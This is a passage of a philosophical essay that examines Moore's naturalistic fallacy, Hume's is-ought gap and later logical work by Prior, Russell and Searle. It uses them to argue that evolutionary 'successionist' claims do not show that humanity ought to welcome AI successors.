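In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore was interested in what is good in itself. Many people think the world is better simply for having friendship in it, but hardly anyone thinks this about dentist's drills, which are good for mending teeth. Moore wanted to know what people attribute to friendship when they call it good in this sense. He admitted that his answer, "good is good, and that is the end of the matter", might disappoint them.

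Moore thought that nobody can define good. To define a thing, in his sense, is to list its parts and how they fit together, whereas a dictionary definition only reports how people use a word. We can define a horse because it has parts, such as four legs, a heart and a liver. We can even define a chimaera for someone who has never heard of one, if they know what a lioness, a goat and a snake look like. Moore thought good was like yellow, which has no parts. A physicist can describe the light that makes us see yellow, but people knew the colour long before anyone discovered light waves, so the waves can't be what they meant by "yellow".

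Moore still thought we could find out which things are good. He distinguished "good", the quality, from "the good", the things that have it, and he expected to be able to define the second. To illustrate what such a definition might look like, he used the claim that intelligence alone is good. Pleasure may be good, and even the only good thing, without "good" meaning "pleasant", just as an orange is yellow although "yellow" doesn't mean "orange".

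Moore also argued that defining "good" leaves people unable to settle disagreements about it. Suppose one successionist defines "good" as "more complex" and another defines it as "using more energy". They seem to disagree about which future is best, but if each is only saying what follows from his own definition, neither can show that the other is wrong. Moore compared this to one man saying that a triangle is a circle and another saying that it is a straight line. The two successionists might instead be arguing about how most people use the word "good", but common usage would be a poor reason to hand the world over to AI.

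### The open-question argument

Moore's main argument against defining "good" is a test that philosophers now call the *open-question argument*. Applied to "more evolved", it goes like this:

1. Suppose that "better" simply means "more evolved".
2. Then someone who asks whether the more evolved of two things is better is asking whether the more evolved thing is more evolved.
3. Nobody who understands the words could seriously wonder about that.
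4. But people can seriously wonder whether the more evolved thing is better.
5. So "better" does not mean "more evolved".

The whole argument depends on step 4. In a later lecture, *Naturalistic Definitions of 'Right'*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross found two main ideas in "more evolved": coming later in time and being more complex. Online fraud run through a dozen shell companies came later than pickpocketing and is more complex. Someone can ask whether it is better conduct without misunderstanding the word "better", and most people would answer no.

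Spencer would have objected that fraud is not highly evolved conduct, because he measured how evolved conduct is by how much life it supports. One can then ask whether more life is better. Spencer himself asked this when he considered whether evolution had been a mistake. If "better" had meant "more evolved" to him, he could not have taken the question seriously.

The result is the same for "more intelligent". A skilled poisoner is more intelligent than a clumsy one, but we can still ask whether he is a better man. We can ask the same kind of question about whole societies. Nick Bostrom imagined a highly intelligent economy made up of unconscious modules, and he called it a catastrophe. Some readers may disagree with him, but he didn't contradict himself, as he would have by describing a triangle with four sides.

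Intelligence is harder to dismiss than being highly evolved, though, because many people think it is good in itself. Moore's test does not count against that belief, but it does mean that they can't make it true by definition. If intelligence is one good thing among several, a more intelligent world might still be worse because it has less of the others. According to *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* (Sinclair, 2019), Moore thought that the most valuable things by far were states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. On that view, Bostrom's economy would have almost nothing of value in it, while AIs that enjoyed music and one another's company might have a great deal.

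Moore's own example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* was a subtler definition, on which "good" means "what we desire to desire". This is quite plausible. A smoker trying to quit wants cigarettes but doesn't want to want them, which fits with his not calling them good. But he can still ask whether it is good to have these desires about his desires. Moore thought this was a simple question, and not the question of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire something.

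### "Natural" as normal or necessary

In his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore considers the old advice to live according to nature. It can't mean that everything natural is good, because disease is as natural as health. People who give the advice must mean "natural" in some narrower sense, so Moore tries "normal" and "necessary".

Health is the best example for the view that what is normal is good, because nature seems to determine what health is, and health is obviously good. Moore replied that if "healthy" means "in the normal state for an organism", it is not obvious that being healthy is always good, since Socrates and Shakespeare were not normal. Some books of the time did argue that genius is a disease, and used this to suggest that nobody should encourage it. Moore thought they confused two senses of "healthy". In everyday speech, the word already implies "good", but in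 a scientific definition it does not. He compared it to "bull", which could mean either an animal or a kind of Irish joke. He was willing to believe that health is good, as long as nobody claimed to have proved it from a definition.

People who use "natural" to mean "necessary" tell us to live more like "savages and beasts", who supposedly do only what survival requires. Moore answered that we may excuse an act because it keeps someone alive, but that this is no reason to praise the act or to do only what survival requires. He wrote that, for all anyone had shown, life might be worth living only because it lets us study metaphysics. He also quoted an ancient dialogue, sometimes attributed to Lucian, in which a speaker nearly laughs at hearing animals praised and says that lions do not love, but they do not philosophise either. Seth's reply to Hardy about the rabbits is similar.

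Neither sense of "natural" helps a successionist much. AI is a very unusual product of nature, and life existed for billions of years without it. Successionists need "natural" to mean the direction in which nature is moving, which is the sense Moore turned to next.

### Moore on Spencer

The section on evolution in *Naturalistic Ethics* starts with Darwin. Moore thought it was easy to see why people took evolution to be a movement from lower to higher, because human beings had survived, and so had the "higher races", who had outlasted peoples such as the North American Indians. He wrote, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," which reduces the evidence that those peoples were "lower" to a fact about killing. Leslie Stephen had wondered whether replacing them was a gain for the world. Moore then used the cooling Earth, as Huxley had, to show that Darwin's theory explains which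 species survive, not whether their survival is good.

Moore then traced Spencer's argument in *The Data of Ethics*. Spencer spends two chapters arguing that peaceful and cooperative conduct is more evolved than other conduct, then announces that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. But he has shown, at most, that such conduct is more evolved, and he would also have to show that more evolved conduct is better. Moore thought Spencer could have missed such a large gap only because he half assumed that "more evolved" and "better" meant the same thing.

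In his next chapter, however, Spencer makes pleasure the standard, so more evolved conduct is better only if it brings more pleasure. Moore concluded that this was probably Spencer's main view, but was unsure whether Spencer had given up evolution as a standard.

The two standards can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people in one society each have one more unit of pleasure than of pain, while 100 people in another each have twenty more. The first society has a total surplus of 1,000 units and the second has 2,000. Someone who values only pleasure has to prefer the smaller society. But Spencer held that more life is better as long as life is worth living, which favours the larger one. He therefore seems to have valued the quantity of life for its own sake as well.

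Moore admitted that Spencer was not the clearest example, and said that the French writer Jean-Marie Guyau would have been a better one. He claimed only that Spencer had been influenced by the idea that "better" means "more evolved", not that Spencer definitely believed it. That charge is hard to disprove, but the gap in Spencer's argument is there whatever he believed. Spencer tried to fill it by claiming that everybody judges life by its surplus of pleasure. Moore called this absolutely false, and he was right to doubt it, since anyone who values knowledge or justice for its own sake is a counterexample.

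### Meaning, criterion and direction

At the end of the discussion, Moore distinguished several views that people often confuse. The open-question argument applies directly to the view that "better" *means* "more evolved".

Someone else may hold that evolution's direction is a *criterion* of the better, a sign of where to find it. Moore saw no fallacy in this. But before we can use the sign, we have to decide what is good and then check that more evolved things have more of it. Moore doubted that we would still need evolution's help by then. He added that evolution could have been progress on the whole without every change being an improvement. Walking upright, for instance, freed our hands but gave many of us bad backs. AI successors would differ from us in many ways, and we can't work out which differences are improvements from a general belief in progress.

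Moore also accepted that the theory of evolution can help us learn what is possible and how to achieve it. For example, a biologist who knows how bacteria evolve can advise a hospital on using antibiotics, but the goal of keeping patients alive does not come from the theory.

Moore reserved the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" for the view that we ought to move in evolution's direction *simply because it is evolution's direction*. He thought that, unless some metaphysical theory supported it, this view could rest only on a confused belief that "good" means the side on which nature is working.

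Here Moore went too far. Someone might believe that we ought to follow evolution as a basic principle, as others believe we ought to keep our promises, and not as a definition. This person can agree that the question is open and answer yes. The principle is hard to accept, since it would require us to welcome Huxley's algae if evolution were heading there, but that is an objection to what the principle requires and not to a definition. Because Moore believed that nobody can prove or disprove claims about what is good in itself, he could only ask the person to think about the algae again.

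### Appeals to nature and the is-ought gap

People often use "naturalistic fallacy" to mean the *appeal to nature*, the argument that something is good because it is natural. For example, a shopper might think a herbal remedy must be good for him because it comes from a plant. Moore criticised such arguments, but his fallacy is different. In his summary of *Naturalistic Ethics*, he says that it consists in identifying the simple notion we mean by "good" with some other notion. A philosopher who defines "good" as "pleasant" commits it without recommending anything natural, and so does a theologian who defines it as "commanded by God". A shopper who buys herbal remedies because he has read that they have fewer side effects may have his facts wrong, but he does not commit Moore's fallacy, because he has not defined "good" as anything.

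The other common target is the *is-ought gap*, the claim that no valid argument reaches a conclusion about what ought to be from premises only about what is. If someone says, "AI is more evolved than we are, so it is better", the conclusion doesn't follow. Adding the premise that "better" means "more evolved" makes the argument valid, because, as Pigden points out in *Naturalism*, a definition counts as an extra premise. The is-ought objection then no longer applies, but Moore's objection is that the new premise is false.

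Even philosophers use the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" in different ways. The summary in *The naturalistic fallacy*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, lists deriving an "ought" from an "is" as one of three meanings writers have given the phrase. It helps to distinguish this mistake from a false definition of "good", because a successionist can fill the gap between "is" and "ought" by adding a premise but can't repair a false definition that way.

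Of the three criticisms, Huxley most clearly anticipated the one against appeals to nature, when he said that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. He came close to the is-ought gap in 1871, when he distinguished what the state is from what it ought to be. His complaint that people confuse "fittest" with "best" also resembles Moore's complaint that Spencer confused "more evolved" with "higher".

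Huxley did not anticipate Moore's claim that "good" is indefinable, and he may have made the kind of mistake Moore warned against. In his letter of November 1892, he wrote that moral duty consists in following the rules that contribute to the welfare of society. If he meant this as a definition, it fails Moore's test, because whether we ought to follow those rules remains an open question. Moore made a similar mistake. *Principia Ethica* defines what we ought to do as what will produce the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell soon pointed out that this definition also fails Moore's test, and Moore gave it up.

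### Frankena's objection

In *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), the American philosopher William Frankena accused Moore of assuming what he had to prove. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes there is one property with two names. Moore says this person has confused two properties, but he is entitled to say so only if he already knows there are two.

The open-question argument is meant to show that goodness and pleasantness are two different properties, but the same objection applies to it. If "good" means "pleasant", the meanings of the words settle the question "Is pleasure good?", even if it seems open to us. Moore can't assume that the question *is* open without assuming that the definition is wrong.

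Moore's defenders reply that asking whether pleasure is good doesn't seem like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. We can easily imagine two sensible people disagreeing about the first question, but it is hard to imagine them disagreeing about the second. Sinclair explains that this version of the argument gives us a reason to doubt the definition but doesn't prove it false, since our feeling that there is something to argue about could be an illusion.

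A correct definition can still seem open to question if it is not obvious. A child who can pick out circles may wonder whether every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. After ten minutes with a pair of compasses, she will probably see that this is what a circle is. Ross argued that this does not happen with "good". Even people convinced that only pleasure is good do not come to feel that "pleasure is good" merely explains what a word means.

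Frankena was right that calling a definition a fallacy does not refute it. Moore later described his writing on the subject as "a mass of confusions", though he still thought it contained something true and important. How much the objection matters depends on the definition. A careful one, such as "what an informed and impartial person would approve of", might turn out to be like the definition of a circle, which people can come to accept by thinking about it. "More evolved" is a much worse candidate. Since the 1870s, people who know exactly what it means have disputed whether the more evolved is better, and thinking harder about the words has not brought them closer to agreement.

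### "Water is H₂O"

A different objection, influential since the 1970s, is that Moore did not distinguish between the meaning of a word and the property it names. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, since people talked about water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry. A medieval farmer who had been told about hydrogen and oxygen could sensibly have asked whether water was made of them, even though water is H₂O. An open question therefore shows, at most, that two terms differ in meaning, and they may still name the same property.

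Moral naturalists such as Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, who hold that moral facts are natural facts, have built on this reply. They can agree with Moore that no natural term means the same as "good" and still say that goodness is a natural property, which we discover by investigating the world.

Others have answered that goodness is not like water. Derek Parfit argued that our idea of water has a gap, because by "water" we mean whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. Chemists filled the gap with H₂O. But we don't use "good" to mean whatever explains something, so our idea of goodness has no such gap to fill.

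Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined another world very like ours. Suppose happiness lies behind people's use of "good" in our world, and reproductive success lies behind it in theirs. One of us says that it is good to care for the very old, and one of them says that it isn't. If "good" worked like "water", the two speakers would be talking about different properties and could both be right. But they seem to disagree about how to treat old people, which Horgan and Timmons took as evidence that "good" does not work like "water". A naturalist can insist that the speakers don't really disagree, though this is hard to believe if they have to decide together how a hospital should treat its patients.

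Pigden, who thinks naturalism survives Moore's attack, raises a practical difficulty. Chemists could collect water before they knew what it was made of. Researchers trying to discover what goodness is would likewise need some way to detect it first, and Pigden argues that this requires at least a rough analysis of "good" in terms of things people can observe. If so, naturalists can't entirely avoid questions about meaning.

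A successionist could use the comparison with water to claim that being better and being more evolved have turned out to be the same property. Moore's test can't rule this out, but a single exception would. If the two are the same property, nothing can be more evolved without being better, just as there can't be water without hydrogen if water is H₂O. Suppose complexity and intelligence make something more evolved. Then anyone who agrees with Bostrom that an economy with great complexity and intelligence but nobody in it would be worse than what we have now already accepts an exception.

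According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers are nowhere near a consensus on the open-question argument. Some still use it, and others think one of these objections decisively refutes it. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of 1,719 respondents accepted or leaned towards *moral realism*, roughly the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, and 26% favoured anti-realism. Those 62% don't necessarily agree with Moore, since his critics Boyd, Sturgeon and Brink are also realists.

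Not all anti-realists reject Moore's argument. Some hold that calling a thing good expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing the thing. On their view, whether something more evolved is good remains an open question because you can describe a thing as more evolved without approving of it. They can therefore disagree with Moore about what goodness is and still agree that "good" doesn't mean "more evolved".

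### Definition and coincidence

The logician Arthur Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (1949), argued that Moore had refuted only inconsistent naturalists. Prior's example is a man who announces that nothing is good except what promotes survival and, when asked how he knows, says that this is what "good" means. He wants his announcement to be both important news and impossible to deny. But if his definition is right, he has announced only that what promotes survival promotes survival.

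Prior thought such a man could escape by being consistent. He could admit that his principle is a truism and say that there is no further quality of goodness to discover. Prior suggested that the man should then call his subject something like "Biological Strategy" instead of ethics.

A successionist could do the same and define "better" as only "further along the trend". Moore couldn't accuse him of inconsistency. But Brad Carson, who told Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, could then agree that AI successors would be "better" and still oppose them. To persuade Carson to welcome them, the successionist would have to show that they would be better in the sense Carson cares about, which doesn't follow from the definition.

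Few successionists, if any, openly define "good" in this way. One of Moore's examples of the fallacy was the physicist John Tyndall's advice to "conform to the laws of matter", which Moore thought replaced ethics with physics. Effective accelerationists similarly speak of following the "will of the universe", but on Moore's account they commit the fallacy only if this is what they mean by "good". Phrases such as "next step" and "higher intelligence" probably cause confusion more often, since a speaker can use them to describe a sequence while the audience hears praise.

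Moore's argument does not refute a successionist who says only that the more evolved and the better coincide. Ross accepted a limited version of this claim. He thought that our animal ancestors sought food and safety only for themselves and their young, while many people now care about their whole community and some care about all of humanity. Later conduct therefore tends to do good to more people, and more of it is right. But Ross held that it is right because it does more good, not because it comes later. By the same reasoning, if AI successors did more good than we do, that would count in their favour, but it would count just as much if they had come before us.

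## Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Moore's objection has little force against a successionist who doesn't define "good", but that successionist still has to derive a duty to welcome AI from facts about evolution. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about this kind of inference in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), more than a century before Darwin published his theory.

Hume wrote that every system of morality he had read began with statements about what "is" or "is not", such as proofs that God exists or observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switched to statements about what "ought" or "ought not" to be. He thought readers hardly noticed this change, although it mattered a great deal. Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he wanted authors to explain how they could deduce it from statements of a different kind, a step that seemed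 to him "altogether inconceivable". He added that attention to this point would overturn "all the vulgar systems of morality" and show that reason does not perceive the difference between vice and virtue.

Scholars disagree about what this passage claims. Many readers take it to say that no argument can get from facts to values. On a more cautious reading, Hume says only that the deduction *seems* inconceivable, and he asks writers for a reason without denying that they could find one. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, thinks Hume was making a point about logic. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that is missing from its premises. If so, a valid argument can't have an "ought" in its conclusion unless there is one in its premises.

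This reading fits what Hume did elsewhere. He defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and he used definitions of this sort to argue from people's feelings about promises to a duty to keep them. If he had thought that values could never be derived from facts, he would have been breaking his own rule. Pigden therefore separates what logic can do alone from what it can do with definitions. "Fritz has no wife" doesn't follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone. You also need "No bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition. On Pigden's reading, Hume denied only that logic alone leads from "is" to "ought". Moore used the open-question argument to address whether a definition could help.

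Hume's own definition of virtue would not help the trend argument much. Under that definition, welcoming AI successors would be virtuous only if well-informed, impartial people approved of it, and they might be horrified by it whichever way evolution was heading.

### The missing premise

Without its bridge premise, the trend argument looks like this:

1. Evolution tends towards greater intelligence.
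2. AI taking over from humanity is the next step in that direction.
3. So we ought to welcome AI successors.

We can test whether an argument is valid by keeping its form and changing its subject. An old car left outdoors tends towards more rust. Rust in the brake pipes is the next step in that direction. So the owner ought to welcome rust in the brake pipes. Both premises could be true, but the conclusion is absurd, so this form of argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion. Someone can therefore accept 1 and 2 and reject 3 without making a mistake in logic.

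Any of these bridge premises would repair the argument:

- We ought to welcome whatever evolution leads to.
- We ought to welcome whatever is better, and "better" means "further along in evolution".
- We ought to welcome whatever is probably good, and what evolution leads to is probably good.
- We ought to welcome whatever nobody can prevent. (This one also needs the factual premise that nobody can prevent AI succession.)
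- We ought to welcome whatever brings more intelligence into the universe.

All five contain an "ought", including the one that contains a definition. Even if AI successors would be better than us, concluding that we ought to welcome them requires a further premise, which is open to dispute. For example, you have no duty to give your children to your neighbour, even if she is a better parent than you are.

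Sutton's 2026 abstract contains an explicit bridge premise. His words "in which case" amount to the conditional that if AI is the universe's next step, we should embrace it. Anyone who accepts both this conditional and the claim that AI is the next step has to accept that we should embrace AI. But a critic who doubts that conclusion will doubt the conditional for the same reasons.

### Prior's dilemma

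The logician Arthur Prior accepted Hume's claim in the 1940s and then changed his mind. In *The Autonomy of Ethics*, Prior (1960) attacked it with an argument that relies mainly on the word "or". If a sentence is true, it stays true when you add "or" and any other sentence. For example, if it is raining, then it is raining or the moon is made of cheese.

Prior's argument works with any subject, including AI. "AI is advancing" entails "AI is advancing or we ought to welcome AI successors". We can call the second sentence the *mixed sentence*, since half of it is descriptive and half is normative. We then have to decide whether the whole sentence counts as normative.

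If it does, we have just derived a normative sentence from the purely descriptive premise that AI is advancing. If it doesn't, we can use it as a descriptive premise in another argument:

1. AI is advancing or we ought to welcome AI successors.
2. AI is not advancing.
3. So we ought to welcome AI successors.

This is valid too, and its conclusion is certainly normative. Either way, an "ought" has come from an "is".

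This doesn't help a successionist, however. To get a duty out of the mixed sentence, he has to add that AI is *not* advancing, but his only support for the mixed sentence was that AI *is* advancing. If he asserts both, he contradicts himself, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that we ought to ban AI. He might have another reason to believe the mixed sentence, but he would need to state it, and it would have to support the claim that if AI is not advancing, we ought to welcome AI successors, which is a strange thing for a successionist to believe.

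Prior had still refuted the simple version of Hume's claim. Most logicians who later worked on the problem thought Hume was right about something, and they tried to state it in a form that Prior's examples didn't refute.

### How logicians restated the gap

In a proof published in 1997, Gerhard Schurz showed that if a valid argument has an "ought" in its conclusion but none in its premises, you can replace whatever the "ought" applies to with anything else, and the argument will still be valid. For example, "AI is advancing" entails "AI is advancing or we ought to welcome AI successors", but it equally entails "AI is advancing or we ought to smash every computer". As Pigden explains, you can never use an "ought" of this kind to choose one action over another.

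In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell points out a drawback of Schurz's method. It needs an agreed list of normative words at the start, but people who propose counterexamples to Hume often disagree with his defenders about which words are normative.

Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that Prior's trick also works against claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as the claim that facts about the past don't entail facts about the future. For example, "AI advanced last year" entails "AI advanced last year or it will advance next year". Restall and Russell looked for one repair that would cover all such cases. Their first attempt counted mixed sentences, such as Sutton's conditional, as neither descriptive nor normative, so it did not settle whether such sentences follow from the facts.

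Russell's later theorem fills it. She proved the theorem on her own in *How to Prove Hume's Law* and developed the approach in a book, *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). The approach uses *models*, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. Each model has a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and at least one is "superb", meaning everything in it is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that people keep their promises" is true in a model if people keep their promises in all its superb worlds. A *norm shift* changes only which worlds are superb.

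Russell calls a sentence *normative* if there is at least one model in which a norm shift would turn it from true to false. A set of premises is *descriptive* if no norm shift in any model could do this to it. Her theorem is then:

> Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion remains true under every norm shift of every model in which the premises are true.

An example illustrates the proof. Suppose AI is advancing in the actual world, and there are two other possible worlds, one where people welcome AI successors and one where they turn them away. If only the welcoming world is superb, it is true that we ought to welcome them. If the norms shift so that only the other world is superb, that is no longer true, but AI is still advancing. The premise can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the premise doesn't entail the conclusion. Adding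 facts about brain size or entropy makes no difference, because a norm shift doesn't alter those either.

Descriptive premises can prove only conclusions that would hold whatever the right standards were. The facts of evolution alone therefore cannot prove that we ought to welcome AI successors, because someone with different standards could accept all those facts and still say, without contradicting themselves, that we ought not to.

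The theorem also answers Prior's dilemma. The mixed sentence is normative, but where AI is advancing it stays true under any norms, so it falls under the "unless" clause. The premises of Prior's other argument, taken together, are not descriptive, because if AI is not advancing, the mixed sentence depends entirely on its second half, which a change in norms can make false. Sutton's conditional is also normative. One can prove it from the facts by showing that AI is *not* the next step, since a conditional with a false "if" clause is true in this logic, but that would not help Sutton.

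### The exception for what is necessary

The "unless" clause might seem to help people who think AI succession is inevitable. In Russell's logic, every superb world is a possible world, so whatever is true in all possible worlds is true in all the superb ones. "Necessarily, AI will succeed us" therefore entails "It ought to be that AI will succeed us". In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010), Peter Vranas had used the step from "necessary" to "obligatory" as a counterexample to Hume's claim.

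But "necessary" here means true in every possible world, including any where life never began, which is much stronger than "too late to stop". The "ought" is also very weak, since in the same sense seven ought to be a prime number. And even if AI succession happened in every possible world, people could still hate it in some of them, so it wouldn't follow that we ought to *welcome* it.

A more ordinary principle is that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can prevent AI succession, then nobody has a duty to prevent it. This argument moves from a fact to a conclusion about duty, and George Mavrodes offered it as a problem for Hume in 1964. A successionist could use it to answer opponents who tell him to stop. But people have no duty to welcome an earthquake because they cannot prevent it, and the argument would not give those opponents a duty to welcome succession either.

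### Proof and evidence

Russell's theorem is about proof, but we also reason from evidence that falls short of proof. Facts about the past don't entail facts about the future, yet we rely on them every time we plant a garden. The trend argument also depends on such evidence, because the growth of intelligence so far doesn't entail that it will continue. A successionist could likewise say that evolution's record is good evidence that we ought to follow it.

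The theorem allows this. But, as Moore pointed out, the successionist would first have to judge which of evolution's results were good, and would then be arguing from values as well as facts.

The theorem also doesn't show that moral claims are mere opinion. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that, by much the same reasoning, you can't derive claims about the future from claims about the past, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future can't be true. His own restatement of Hume's claim makes the gap look even less special, because it also implies that you can't derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, except in the trivial way that Prior's "or" allows.

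### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle thought he could derive an "ought" that did real work. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, began with a man speaking:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has made Smith a promise.
3. By promising, he has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. So he now has that obligation.
5. So he ought to give Smith the money.

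Searle admitted that most of these steps need extra premises, but he argued that none of them has to be moral. To get from 1 to 2, we need to know that Jones was conscious, spoke English, wasn't acting in a play, and so on, which are all matters of fact. To get from 2 to 3, we need only know what a promise is, since promising *is* placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold if other things are equal.

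Critics objected to the phrase "other things being equal". Jones may have a relative who will starve without the five dollars, and saying that no other duty outweighs his promise sounds like a moral judgement. Searle's answer was that he could move the phrase into the conclusion, making it "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden, who rejects the derivation, agrees that this would still be a moral conclusion.

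R. M. Hare's reply has held up better, and Pigden illustrates it with a duel. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then Prime Minister, of plotting to introduce Catholicism, and Wellington challenged him. Under the code of duelling, Winchilsea then ought to have fought or apologised. We can understand that code and still deny that he had any moral duty to take part. In the same way, Jones's words imply only that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that he really ought to pay, we have to add that people ought to follow those rules. Nearly everyone believes this, so it is easy to overlook, but the English radical William Godwin, who understood what a promise was, denied it in 1793. He held that we should do whatever is just and that promising to do it adds nothing.

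Searle tried to separate the two cases by arguing that obligations require consent, which Jones gave and Winchilsea didn't. Pigden answers that people have often recognised duties they never agreed to, such as duties to their parents. Consent does make promising a fairer practice than duelling. That is a good reason to follow the rules of promising, but it is a moral reason.

Even if Searle was right, his method needs a promise, and evolution hasn't made one. Natural selection doesn't speak to anybody, and it meets none of the conditions Searle listed for Jones. Promises also bind only those who make them, so even if evolution had somehow promised the future to AI, we would not be obliged to keep that promise.

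People can make promises themselves. A company might promise one of its AI systems never to delete it, and might then have a duty to keep its word. That duty would be the same whether or not AI was the next step in evolution.

### How readily people infer "ought" from "is"

The step from "is" to "ought" often feels natural, even though it is so doubtful. In *Bias in Explanation Underlies "Is"-to-"Ought" Inferences*, Tworek and Cimpian (2016) suspected that this comes from how people explain things. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think of the roses' beauty. We are less likely to think of the flower trade, which needed something it could import in bulk in February. Explaining a custom by the nature of the things involved makes the custom seem inevitable, which makes it easy to think that things should be this way.

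Tworek and Cimpian tested this in five studies with 629 adults and children. In one, 122 American adults read passages about common habits, such as the fact that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether each habit was good or as it should be. They also rated explanations of other customs, such as the use of black at funerals. Those who preferred explanations based on the nature of the things involved were more likely to approve of the common habits, with a correlation of 0.30. This held after the researchers adjusted for education, reasoning ability, politics and belief in a just world. In a similar study of 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation was 0.45.

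Correlations can't show which came first, so the researchers also varied the explanations people were given. They had 132 adults read strongly worded historical explanations, such as that people give flowers because florists advertise well, while 135 others read the same facts without explanations. The first group approved of common habits slightly less, averaging 5.45 on a nine-point scale against 5.78, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. In the last study, 48 children heard explanations of both kinds. They were less inclined to say things were as they should be after hearing a historical explanation, such as that brides wear white because an important queen did. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations.

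These effects are modest, and an average of 5.78 is not far above the middle of the scale, so the adults approved only mildly of what is common. Some may have approved simply because they like pizza. A study of 112 adults dealt with part of this problem by comparing common practices with uncommon ones, such as giving sweaters on Valentine's Day. The preference for explanations based on the nature of things predicted approval of only the common practices. A replication with 168 people found the same difference, but another study, in which the contrast between common and uncommon practices was less sharp, did not.

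People think about animals in a similar way. *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts* (Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo, 2022) describes how knowing that most zebras have stripes leads people to think that zebras *should* have stripes.

None of these researchers asked about AI, and a question about pizza is very different from one about the replacement of humanity. But AI's rise can also be explained in both ways. Beff Jezos and bayeslord explain it by the nature of energy and intelligence. Someone else might point to cheap computer chips, eager investors and companies afraid of falling behind. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, the explanation from thermodynamics should make AI's rise seem more like something that ought to happen, even to a reader who has heard no argument that it ought to.

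### When the premise is supplied

An argument with a missing premise can still have a true conclusion, and the missing premise can be true as well. The advice about the last bus, for example, left out a premise but was probably good advice.

Opponents of succession also leave out premises. The argument "AI successors would bring humanity to an end, so we ought to prevent them" is invalid, like the trend argument, without the added premise that we ought to prevent the end of humanity. Most people will accept that premise much more readily than a duty to follow evolution, but it doesn't follow from the facts either, and neither does Huxley's duty to make life better.

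"You can't get an ought from an is" is a good reply to someone who offers only facts. It no longer works once they add a moral premise, such as that we ought to bring as much consciousness into the universe as we can. Critics then have to say what is wrong with that premise.

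## Later attempts to derive duties from evolution

Several twentieth-century biologists and philosophers knew these criticisms and still tried to derive duties from evolution. Their motive is easy to understand. In *The Decent of Man*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (2017) finds it a little odd that Moore and his followers saw no moral importance in Darwin's theory, even though everyone agreed that it had changed our picture of the world. These later writers also stated their bridge premises more openly than most defenders of the trend argument do, so their premises are easier to judge.

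### Julian Huxley's answer to his grandfather

In 1943, fifty years after Thomas Henry Huxley's lecture, his grandson Julian Huxley, also a biologist, gave a Romanes Lecture called "Evolutionary Ethics". Four years later he published the two lectures together as *Evolution and Ethics*, with his own introduction and conclusion.

Julian Huxley thought his grandfather had set morality against evolution only because he viewed evolution too narrowly. Julian held that human societies also evolve, by passing on ideas and customs as well as genes, so people who restrain the struggle for existence are continuing evolution rather than fighting it.

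He also thought biologists could show that evolution had made real progress, which he defined as growing control over the environment and growing independence of it. A lizard slows down on a cold morning, a mouse keeps warm by burning food, and a person can light a fire. Progress also had to leave room for more progress. Insects have done very well for hundreds of millions of years, but he regarded them as a dead end. He believed that only human beings could still take evolution much further, and that they ought to. His argument goes roughly like this:

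1. Some lines of descent have gained control and independence without losing the capacity to gain more.
2. This is progress.
3. We ought to continue progress.
4. So we ought to continue gaining control and independence.

Premise 3, the bridge premise, sounds obvious because "progress" usually means change for the better. But Julian had defined the word in terms of control and independence. If it means only that, premise 2 is true by definition and premise 3 is open to dispute. If it means improvement, premise 3 is easy to accept, but premise 2 is a moral judgement that no biologist can infer from fossils.

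The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, a former student of Moore's, reviewed the lecture in the journal Mind in 1944. Ruse quotes him as writing that he was "unable to see" how the theory of evolution had "any direct bearing" on whether experiences or states of affairs are good or bad in themselves. The word "direct" leaves room for biology to show what is possible and how to achieve it, as Moore had allowed.

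In an 1892 essay that Goslee quotes, Julian's grandfather, Thomas Henry, wrote that the amount and severity of pain had increased with every advance in the scale of evolution. The ability to plan for winter, for example, also lets an animal dread it. If Thomas Henry was right, control and independence, which Julian used as his measure, could keep increasing while lives got worse.

Julian also held that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, and to respect human individuality. These attractive principles would rule out Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules, where nobody would be left to value anything, but they are not findings about evolution. If Julian had relied only on control and independence, his measure could favour AI successors over us. AI systems need no air or sleep. For now they depend on power stations and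 the people who run them, but if they learned to run the power stations themselves, they might have more control and independence than any mammal. A successionist could then use Julian's argument with AI in place of humans as the ones to carry evolution on.

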